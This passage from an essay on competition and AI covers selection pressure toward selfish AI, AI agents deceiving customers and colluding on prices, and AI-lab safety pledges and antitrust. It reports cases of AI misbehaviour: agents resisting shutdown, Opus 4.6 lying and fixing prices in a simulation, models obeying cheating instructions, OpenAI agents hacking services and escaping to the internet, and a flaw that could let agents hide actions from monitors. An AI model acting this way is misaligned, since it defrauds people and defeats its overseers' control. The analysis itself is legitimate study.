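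The New York study comes closer to observing selection, because 2,004 of the facilities opened during those four years. These newcomers had few customers and poor odds of survival, and they couldn't attract drivers by charging less. Bennett and colleagues found that competition increased leniency more among newcomers than among established garages. This could still be adaptation if newcomers cheat to build up a clientele and then become stricter, as one economic model predicts. It would be selection if strict newcomers closed more often than lenient ones.

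Regulators can select against cheating by closing the garages that do it. In 2010 New York carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, suspended the licences of 109 facilities, and revoked those of 66, about 0.6 per cent of all facilities.

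## Does competition make AI systems themselves deceptive or selfish?

In New York garages, people decided whether to fake emissions tests. Companies are now handing many such decisions to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, and keeping the agents that bring in the most money. Competition could therefore select among AI systems as well as firms.

### The argument from natural selection

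Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case that competition makes AI systems deceptive or selfish in a 2023 paper. He started from the biologist Richard Lewontin's point that natural selection can happen without genes, because it requires only that individuals differ, that offspring resemble their parents, and that some differences help individuals leave more offspring than others.

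AI systems seem to meet all three conditions. Companies adapt models to different jobs and put different limits on them. Developers build each new version from the last one or copy what worked for a rival. Customers keep the systems that perform well and drop the others, so some designs spread and others disappear.

Hendrycks then argued that this process favours selfishness, meaning behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. Suppose one firm tells its AI sales agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also commit profitable offences that nobody will detect. An agent that is awkward to switch off will stay in use longer, and one that exaggerates its usefulness will attract more buyers. Hendrycks expected companies and armies to adopt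 such agents for fear of losing to rivals, and to check them less and less as they came to rely on them. One careful developer couldn't prevent this, because less careful developers' systems would displace its own.

Selection could also work much faster on software than on firms. Amoral firms with a 5 per cent advantage would take about 90 years to dominate a market, but a type of AI agent with the same advantage could do so in less than two years if firms replaced their agents every week.

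### Evolution or breeding?

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but note that dog breeding does too. Dogs differ, puppies resemble their parents, and breeders decide which dogs have puppies. Many breeds have become meek and obedient because people killed dogs that bit, or didn't let them breed. Selfishness usually helps an animal in the wild, where its offspring depend on its own success in finding food and mates. Boudry and Friederich call this blind selection. AI developers choose which models to release, and they have good reason to drop one that resists its users.

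Bred animals aren't always safe. People have bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for killing. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that selection could make AI systems selfish and dangerous in one case, where the systems, like domestic animals that have gone feral, begin copying themselves without human control and competing for computing power.

The economist Tyler Cowen made a similar argument about consumers in *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (Marginal Revolution, March 2026). Customers who like a company's model buy the next one, which funds more models of the same kind. Cowen thinks this favours usefulness but also sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. He expects armies to select for extreme obedience. He considers these pressures "relatively benign", because the danger in a military model would come from the people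 giving it orders. This doesn't resolve the concern about AI-enabled coups, since a coup leader would want that kind of obedience.

Competition has helped make some dangerous technologies safer. Boudry and Friederich give the example of airlines, which compete partly on their safety records. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Passengers, courts and regulators could see what had gone wrong.

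Whether AI will follow the same path depends largely on whether the people choosing it can see the traits that matter. Dog breeders can see which dogs bite, but potato breeders couldn't see genes and sometimes produced poisonous varieties. A company that buys an AI sales agent can see that its sales have risen, but it may not know what the agent told customers.

An AI system that understood how people were selecting it might also hide its faults. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes what Hendrycks has to prove, because a system would have no reason to hide selfish aims unless it already had them. Selection would also have to make systems slightly more selfish over many generations without any developer noticing and correcting it. This is a good reply to the claim that markets will produce scheming systems, but a model can become deceptive even if neither it nor its developer intends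 to deceive anyone. If customers can't tell false claims from true ones and find the false ones more attractive, a developer who trains a model on their choices will reward false claims.

People who can see the trait don't always reject it, either. Drivers in New York who knew that a garage was lenient went there for that reason. An amoral firm that learns its sales agent is lying will keep the agent as long as the lies bring in more money than they cost.

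### Machines that make machines

Ordinary market prices might solve the problem by making selfish AI unprofitable. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, built an economic model to find out when they would. In the model, AI runs machines that use electricity to make two things: goods for people, and more machines with the same software. Each machine wears out after one round. A number h in its software tells it how many copies to make before it starts on goods. If f(e) is what a machine can produce with an amount e of electricity, people get

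f(e) − h

The best value of h, the number of copies each machine makes of itself, is 1, because each machine then replaces itself and spends the rest of its capacity on goods. Suppose an ordinary machine can make 3 units, so it produces one replacement and 2 units of goods. Firms compete until they make no profit, so the machine's electricity costs the same as 2 units of goods. A small software error then produces a machine with h = 1.1, which makes 1.1 copies of itself and only 1.9 units of goods.

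If buyers can read the software, they can refuse to pay anything for the extra copies. The owner of the faulty machine then earns 1.9 units from goods and pays 2 for electricity. Giving the machine less power doesn't make it profitable, so she unplugs it, and the error dies out without a central authority having to ban it. But this depends on faulty machines selling for less than good ones. Ely and Szentes show that if the prices were the same, owners of faulty machines would break even and the error would spread, even though buyers could see it.

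If nobody can tell the machines apart, the faulty ones get as much electricity as the others, and their number grows by 10 per cent a round while the number of ordinary machines stays the same. Starting at one in a million, the faulty machines would match the ordinary ones in number after about 145 rounds. Machines whose errors produce even more copies would then displace them. As machines multiply, each gets less electricity, until it can only just replace itself. The economy ends up making only machines and no goods for people.

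Real buyers would be somewhere in between, with imperfect information about what each machine does. Ely and Szentes assume that buyers see the number of copies a machine made plus a random error of at most a in either direction. An ordinary machine never shows a reading above 1 + a, so buyers can safely scrap the copies of any machine that does. If G(x) is the probability that the error is no greater than x, the faulty machine's numbers grow each round by a factor of

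h × G(1 + a − h)

The first term is the machine's advantage in copying, and the second is its chance of escaping detection. If the probability of an error falls steadily to zero as its size grows to 0.1, a machine that makes 5 per cent too many copies gets caught 12.5 per cent of the time. Its growth factor is 1.05 × 0.875, or about 0.92, so it dies out. A machine that makes only 1 per cent too many gets caught 0.5 per cent of the time, so its growth factor is 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, and it spreads.

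Ely and Szentes prove that unless buyers have perfect information, some error is small enough to spread, however precise the readings are. The only stable outcome is again the one in which people get nothing. Their proof doesn't establish how long the takeover would take. In the example, a millionfold increase takes about 2,800 rounds. If the readings were ten times as precise, the fastest-spreading error would need about 276,000 rounds. Better monitoring could therefore make the danger negligible in practice without eliminating it.

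The result also depends on readings near the limit being very rare. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would have a 5 per cent chance of catching the machine with 1 per cent too many copies. Its growth factor would be about 0.96, so it would die out.

Unlike anyone in the model, real developers can also keep a tested master copy of the software and install it on every new machine, so small errors cannot build up. This protection would weaken if AI systems designed and trained their own successors, because each generation would be new, with no tested original to return to.

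### Training models to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether rewarding a model for commercial or political success makes it less honest. They used two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements based on American candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

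For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 audience members with different personalities, who commented on the messages and picked their favorite. El and Zou then trained the model in one of two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trained it to imitate the messages that most of the audience had preferred. The other method, which they call text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments, so that it could learn why a message had worked.

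After training, the models competed against their original versions on new material. A larger model, GPT-4o, checked each message against its source for false or harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback. A model that had learned nothing would win 50 per cent of its contests.

| Task | Model | Contests won against original version | False content before training | False content after training |
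|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Some of the falsehoods were small. A pitch for a watch case said it was silicone, which the listing didn't mention, and a post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 instead of at least 78. Populist language in the campaign statements rose from 23 to 25 per cent for Llama and from 27 to 30 per cent for Qwen. Social media posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour also became more common, though they stayed below 2 per cent. Across both training methods, harmful content increased in every comparison except Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell.

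The paper's headline figures make the trade-off between performance and honesty look neater than it was. El and Zou report that a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but those two figures come from different ways of training Llama. They also report that a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, but those two figures come from different models. Only the social media figures, a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement with 188.6 per cent more disinformation, come from a single training run.

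The 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing is also very weak evidence. It amounts to about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those checks it found the same rate, 2.54 per cent, before and after training. The whole increase comes from the other check. The rise in Qwen's disinformation on social media is much better evidence, because the disinformation nearly tripled and the repeated checks agreed closely.

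El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education and income instead of by personal biographies. The trained models still won more contests, and misleading pitches and populism still increased. But on average, disinformation in campaign statements didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Some of the harm therefore depends on the audience.

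In 925 comparisons, real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original's 56.2 per cent of the time, almost exactly the rate in the simulation. This supports using simulated customers to predict which pitch people will choose at first sight. But real customers can also return a watch case that turns out not to be silicone, leave a bad review or complain to a regulator, so a company that trained its model on profits after refunds might get more honest pitches. Voters have fewer ways to punish a false campaign statement, and they may never learn that it was false.

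Both models are small, with about 8 billion parameters, and far less capable than the leading systems of 2026. The experiment can't show whether a more capable model would be better at following the instruction to stay truthful or better at writing falsehoods that the audience and the checker both miss.

El and Zou also did not compare models trained with and without a rival. They trained models to please an audience, which a monopolist might also do to sell more. Competition matters here mainly because sellers find it harder to refuse such training once others are using it. Some companies limit such training. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on the election task, the company's system blocked the job, but they found no similar barrier for sales or social media.

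### Cooperation between AI agents

If developers select for helpfulness, as Boudry and Friederich expect, their models might be less selfish than people. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, found this in one widely used model, GPT-4o. They had it play games that earlier researchers had tried on 112 people. In one game, a version of the prisoner's dilemma, the players get 65 points each if both cooperate and 25 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 90 and the other gets 10. The second player knows what the first has done, so a selfish second player always defects.

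Across six versions of this game, GPT-4o cooperated 97 per cent of the time when it moved first, compared with 30 per cent for people. When the other player had already cooperated, it cooperated 98 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for people. GPT-4o's choices hardly changed with the number of points at stake.

Not all AI models are this generous. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, small models trained to reason through problems in science and programming, almost never cooperated in the same game. Developers can also change a model's behaviour with little training data. Lu and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-4o on 400 examples of self-interested reasoning, and it stopped returning favours altogether. Another copy, trained on 400 examples of reasoning about what would happen if everyone acted the same way, returned them 89 per cent of the time. The breeding analogy fits these results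 well, but they also show how easily a company could get a selfish agent.

Cooperation between AI agents can harm others, such as customers. Lu and colleagues also had agents set prices for two competing firms. The original GPT-4o had been the most cooperative with the other player in the prisoner's dilemma, but it charged customers the most when the instructions hinted at keeping prices high, close to what a monopolist would charge. The self-interested copy charged less, and the copy trained on moral reasoning charged the least. When the instructions stressed competition, the self-interested copy charged the normal competitive price, while the original still charged somewhat more.

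Simpler pricing software can have the same effect. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, cite a 2020 study in which pricing algorithms learned to charge above the competitive level without communicating with each other. They argue that AI systems can cause harm together even if each does exactly what its owner wants. In their imagined example, rival booking agents make phantom restaurant reservations to guarantee tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people go without dinner while tables stand empty. An owner who inspected her agent would find it working well, so choosing agents carefully wouldn't prevent the problem.

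More capable agents have also colluded and lied in simulated businesses. *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), by the testing company Andon Labs, describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated vending machine business for a year. It earned more than any earlier model. It also promised a customer a refund that it never paid, lied to suppliers and persuaded rival agents to fix prices. It was instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, so its behaviour is evidence of what a model may do for an owner who asks only for profit, rather than evidence that the model wanted anything for itself.

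### People who delegate to machines

Owners may be more willing to ask only for profit when a machine does the work. Köbis and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a game in which people rolled a die and earned more for reporting a higher number. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the number themselves. Other participants had a machine report for them and could set its goal anywhere between accuracy and profit. More than 80 per cent of them chose a setting that made it cheat at least some of the time. They didn't have to tell the machine to lie, which probably made them feel less guilty about cheating.

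Far more people stayed honest when they had to write explicit rules for the machine than when they could simply set its goal. A company that tells its sales agent to "increase revenue" is in much the same position as someone who sets the machine's goal to profit. Nobody in the company has to order a lie, so everyone can truthfully deny having ordered one.

Köbis and colleagues also compared human assistants with AI models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of the people refused to carry out fully dishonest instructions, even though obeying would have earned them more, while the models usually obeyed. A firm that replaces its staff with such models therefore loses employees who might have refused. Warnings added to the models' instructions reduced cheating but usually didn't end it. The most effective warning explicitly banned cheating in that particular task, but it was written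 into the user's own request, and a user who wanted to cheat would leave it out.

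## What has competition done to AI companies' safety promises?

In the economic models, owners drop their scruples when they can no longer afford them, or when they expect a rival to do what they refuse to. AI companies have published safety promises for several years, and their record gives a rough test of these ideas. If competition erodes scruples, we should see companies weaken their promises as rivals catch up, starting with the expensive ones. If rents and a good reputation protect scruples, we should see leading companies sometimes delay a model or pay for safeguards even when rivals don't, without losing customers and investors.

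Outsiders learn little from a promise until keeping it requires a sacrifice. A company that promises to stop when its AI reaches some dangerous level sacrifices nothing while its models are far below that level.

### OpenAI's limit on profits

OpenAI began as a non-profit. It later added a for-profit arm that capped what investors could earn and left the rest to the non-profit. Suppose an investor put in $10 million with a cap of 100 times that, or $1 billion, and her stake would be worth $3 billion without the cap. If a long safety test reduced that value to $2 billion, she would still receive $1 billion. The non-profit, which was supposed to care about more than money, would bear the whole loss. Without the cap, the test would cost her $1 billion, so she would have good reason to object to it.

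On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring that removed the cap on investors' profits. Its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, which OpenAI says must advance a stated mission and consider the interests of people other than its shareholders. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the non-profit "remains in control" and put its shares at about $130 billion. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft received 27 per cent of the company, worth about $135 billion, and the deal lifted old restrictions on raising capital. Those figures imply that the company was worth about $500 billion and that the non-profit held about 26 per cent. Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the non-profit had given up stronger control and a far larger claim on future profits, worth hundreds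 of billions of dollars.

When it announced the plan, OpenAI gave competition as its reason. The cap, it wrote, "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many such companies. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most things people can.) Yet if rivals had made enormous profits unlikely, the cap would seldom have applied, and investors would have gained little from its removal. This weakens the charitable reading, which is that the cap was there to stop one company's owners from collecting much of the world's income, and that rivals now make that unlikely. The change also made it easier to raise money, which a developer needs if its competitors are buying chips as fast as they can. This resembles Shleifer's account of young companies that bend their standards because they depend on outside capital.

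OpenAI's non-profit kept some power. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated safety commitments, including a veto for the non-profit over new models. The veto's effectiveness depends on whether the non-profit's directors would use it to hold back a model just as a rival was about to release a better one.

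### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised to introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of ability, for example in helping to make biological weapons, and to pause training if those safeguards weren't ready. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, also describes a commitment to pause.

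Version 3.0, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2026, drops that commitment. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it will adopt whatever others do from a more ambitious set that it recommends for the whole industry. It also publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals, grades itself on them, and reports on its models' risks every three to six months.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for restructuring the policy, in an announcement that doesn't mention the promise to pause. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Anthropic also thought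 no company could meet the policy's highest levels alone. It cited a report in which the research institute RAND called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

A developer without rivals couldn't have achieved that level of security either, but it could have waited until someone worked out how. Anthropic would have had to wait while others carried on. The arithmetic here supports the replacement effect. If five developers each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 9.6 per cent. If one stops, the chance falls to about 7.8 per cent, so that company gives up a year of progress and removes less than a fifth of the danger. It removes even less if its customers and engineers move to a more careless rival.

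The arithmetic leaves out the influence companies have on each other's promises. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own, and that the principles behind these policies helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. If companies do follow each other's example, one that backs away from its promises may lead others to do the same.

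When Anthropic promised to pause if necessary, OpenAI's GPT-4 was far ahead of every other model and Anthropic was one of the followers. It dropped the promise after it had become one of the leaders. Shrinking profits don't easily explain that timing, as they do for Shleifer's shoemaker, who lowers her standards because her income has halved. A better explanation is that the promise was about to become much harder to keep. Anthropic did carry out the part of the policy that it could manage at what it calls reasonable cost. In May 2025 it activated the safeguards known as ASL-3, mainly against people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. It removed the promise to pause before reaching the levels at which it might have had to stop for a long time.

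The promise was also less firm than many people thought. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and it had warned in earlier versions that it might loosen its commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has stopped some of its work twice. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's agents attacked Hugging Face and four other services in July 2026. OpenAI then spent two weeks without running reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves through trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays". OpenAI also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, according to Axios'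 *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Some safety measures are a continuing expense. OpenAI now uses automated monitors to check what its strongest models do during training and testing, and it estimates that the monitors need about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work they check. A rival that skipped the monitoring could do about 20 per cent more of that work on the same chips. Unlike the fixed cost of the safeguard in Basu and colleagues' model, this expense grows with use, so it shouldn't weigh more heavily on small developers than on large ones.

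The second pause began in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to look for other ways out, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced the restart about three weeks later, on 23 October. A day before the announcement, the research groups METR and Redwood Research had reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training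 after security overhaul* (2026).

These pauses show that a leading developer can stop briefly during a race. Together they lasted 25 days and covered only part of OpenAI's work, so a rival would have gained less than a month on the company. They are weak evidence about what OpenAI would do if safety required a year's delay, which in 2024 would have been long enough for several competitors to overtake the leader.

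### Amodei's essay and his rivals' answers

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* reports that he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," and blamed commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom". He had seen little point in a slowdown in 2023, because models then couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive people effectively. He now thought an extra year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent the time on safety research, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*.

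The heads of several rival companies agreed with him. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, said the essay pointed towards the "right path forward" and connected it to his own proposal for an industry body that would test models before release and might one day coordinate a slowdown. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, and President Trump disagreed with the call.

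Amodei also asked for exemptions from antitrust law, which may forbid competitors from agreeing on how fast to develop their products. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation before they began. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supported independent auditors but said a few organisations must not control the frontier. An agreement on pace could protect the public from a race, but it could also shield the companies that join it from new competitors.

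Altman's reply is probably the most informative of these statements, because he promised something that outsiders could check.

### Were the pledges kept?

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a team from METR "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the outside assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Of these, Apollo has published the most detailed terms. The table compares Apollo's terms at OpenAI with METR's at Anthropic, using CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

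| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people with company computers and office space | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of the company's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, and conversations with researchers |
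| Can the company block a finding? | No | Not simply because it is unfavourable |
| What can the company remove? | Narrowly defined material, and METR may dispute this in public | Confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions |
| What may the evaluator say about removals? | It may question them without revealing what was removed | It may explain how they affect its conclusions |

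Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of what Altman promised. He noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, without mentioning the September pledge.

Anthropic came closer to keeping its word, at least with METR. Its other evaluators have less access, and one of them, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, needs the company's approval to publish. Both companies had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets, though Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

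There is less sign of a slowdown. On 5 November, METR published a separate eleven-week review of how fast Anthropic was progressing. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that scores on the company's index of model capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, progress that would have taken two years takes less than 13 months, which removes about as much time as the extra year Amodei hoped to gain for safety research.

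The estimate doesn't prove that Anthropic ignored its chief executive, because it covers a year and he published the essay near the end of it. He was also asking the whole industry to slow down, which is compatible with thinking that one company gains little by slowing alone. But Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to further acceleration.

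Anthropic's revised policy still has a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, and that promise is now being tested. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, read her colleagues' findings and concluded that the company had apparently crossed the threshold already. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company would publish its own analysis of where it stands. A company that judges whether it has passed its own threshold has a commercial reason to read ambiguous evidence in its own favor. Anthropic's record on this is fairly good, since by its own account it has previously adopted safeguards when it was unsure whether it needed them.

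Outsiders can't easily check how competition has affected AI companies' safety promises. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish defended the decision, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might also show other developers how to go faster. Both claims are probably true, but an amoral company would have removed the same evidence for commercial reasons alone.

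### Other explanations

Legal risk could explain OpenAI's pauses even if the company had no scruples. Its agents had broken into other companies' computers, and by October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. Another break-in could have brought lawsuits and lost customers, which even an amoral firm would want to avoid. Legal risk also helps to explain why OpenAI's restructuring didn't go further, since the company had to satisfy two attorneys general.

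Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while most of this was happening, which could explain both the promise it dropped and the access it granted, although Anthropic hasn't given this as a reason. A company preparing to go public wants to look responsible, so it has a reason to invite evaluators. It also wants to look fast. Once it is listed, a firm promise to stop training could frighten investors, and shareholders might sue if the promise misled them.

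Fear of regulation explains what happened in the autumn better than what happened in the spring. In February Anthropic complained that governments were doing too little, so it can't have been trying to head off a strict law. By September the hacking incidents had made new rules more likely, and a company that arranges its own inspections can choose its inspectors. Altman said he would welcome consistent federal requirements. Such rules would put a careful company at little disadvantage, because they would bind its rivals as well.

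Critics such as the investor David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives. A slowdown would appeal to a company in the lead because, if every developer worked at half speed, a lead that now takes rivals three months to close would last six. The wish to protect a lead explains Altman's and Musk's agreement less well if they thought Anthropic was ahead of them, although a slowdown would also make all three companies safer from newcomers.

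OpenAI's account gives little support to the idea that a shortage of computing power can make a pause cheap by freeing chips to serve paying customers. OpenAI described the delays as very costly, and its new monitors use more computing power. A shortage also can't explain why Anthropic sped up. METR was confident that the acceleration wasn't caused by faster growth in training compute, and attributed most of it to AI doing research work.

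Leading companies may also sincerely care about safety, but these explanations make the pauses and the evaluator agreements poor evidence that they will accept a large loss to protect other people. The best evidence remains Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms.

### Did caution cost money?

Anthropic lost some revenue by refusing the Pentagon's terms, but investors still bought its shares readily in November. The refusal may also have attracted customers who admired it, and nobody can separate those sales from the ones Anthropic made because its models were good. OpenAI gave no figure for its delays. Its pauses affected training and internal use, so it could keep selling its existing models throughout.

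It isn't clear whether Anthropic or OpenAI has been more careful. Anthropic turned down the Pentagon and gave METR broad access, but it also dropped its promise to pause and doubled its speed. OpenAI removed its profit cap and took the Pentagon's contract, but it stopped training twice.

Even with an agreed ranking, data from a handful of companies could not show that the market selects against care. The most careful of five developers would have a one in five chance of growing the slowest even if care had no effect on growth. Three years is also a very short period. If a careless company and a careful one began with equal sales, and the careless one grew 5 per cent faster each year, it would have about 54 per cent of their combined sales after three years. A single popular product could easily shift the shares by more than that.

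The changes at OpenAI and Anthropic are adaptation, because the same companies rewrote their own rules. Selection might appear sooner among their employees. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI companies were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control". Jon Benton, who had left shortly before him, said the companies were "underinvesting in safety". If the most worried people keep leaving and less worried people take their jobs, a company could become less scrupulous even if nobody there changes their mind. Two resignations are far too few to show that this is happening, and a company that hires many safety researchers could more than replace those who leave.

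## Which policies would spread ownership and control of AI?

AI companies can drop voluntary commitments, so most proposals for spreading their power rely on law, public money or organised bargaining. Some proposals would share money. For example, a tax on AI companies could pay people $1,000 a year, though this would give them no say in what the companies build. Others would give people some control but no extra income, for example by letting them choose among ten suppliers or run a model on their own computers.

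### Merger control

Competition authorities can block a merger or allow it on conditions. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures concentration within a single market, is little help with the largest AI deals of 2026, because they joined companies that sell different things. Nvidia designs chips, and Hugging Face runs a public library of more than three million open-weight models, so combining them adds nothing to the index in either market. The authorities have to judge whether the merged company could use its strength in one market to gain an advantage in another.

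Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Its chief executive promised that developers would not need Nvidia's chips to use Hugging Face's library. Critics quoted in The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) replied that Nvidia could still arrange for models to run fastest on its own chips. Nvidia could also keep its promise and still give anyone who wanted the newest model a reason to buy its chips, if new models worked on them on the day of release and on a rival's three weeks later.

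US Justice Department officials have asked whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a basic channel for distributing AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. They have also explored whether Nvidia offered more AI chips to customers who bought its networking equipment and processors based on technology from Groq, a chip start-up. When chips are scarce, such an offer can be worth more than a discount. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its engineers in 2025 in a $20 billion deal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia*. An authority that examined only purchases of whole companies would miss deals like this. The inquiry may lead to nothing, and Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

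The department's questions also cover Nvidia's investments, which include stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. A small stake doesn't give the investor control, so it often escapes merger review. Regulators could allow the investment but forbid the terms most likely to do harm, such as a promise to buy chips only from the investor.

SpaceX, which had already merged with Elon Musk's xAI, had a much easier time buying Cursor, a popular tool for writing software with AI, for $60 billion. Regulators approved the purchase on schedule, and it closed on 14 August, two months after the binding agreement, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor with models, and proposed 12 November as the end date. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) attributes the decision to a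 lack of trust, since Musk had admitted under oath that xAI broke OpenAI's terms of service. *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, says that access to models has become a competitive instrument. The immediate damage was small, since OpenAI served 5 per cent of Cursor's customers, according to Cursor's chief executive, and Anthropic promised more computing power for its own models in Cursor, Engadget reported in *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*.

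The best argument against blocking such deals is that some help a challenger. SpaceX was behind OpenAI and Anthropic in selling AI to businesses, and Cursor gave it a product that programmers already used. That argument is much weaker for deals by Nvidia, which already dominates its market.

Akimitsu raises a different objection, that antitrust law can't reach the most concentrated layers of the supply chain because they are in foreign or state hands. That leaves export controls and industrial policy. He finds that mineral reserves are less concentrated than refining wherever reserve data exist, so other countries could build their own refineries. But he overstates the limits of antitrust. American authorities can act against Nvidia, and European authorities can act against ASML and review American deals. In 2024 the European Commission examined Nvidia's $700 million purchase of the software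 company Run:ai at the request of Italy's competition authority, although the deal was below the Commission's usual size threshold (Profit by Pakistan Today, *Nvidia’s $700 million Run:ai acquisition faces EU antitrust scrutiny*, 2024). It later cleared the deal.

### What courts will order

Once a company dominates a market, authorities have to persuade a court to act. The AI Now Institute, a research group that wants to curb large technology companies, called the American cases against Google and Meta major legal wins in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*. The government lost the Meta case later that year, so the Google case is the better test of what a judge will order after the government wins.

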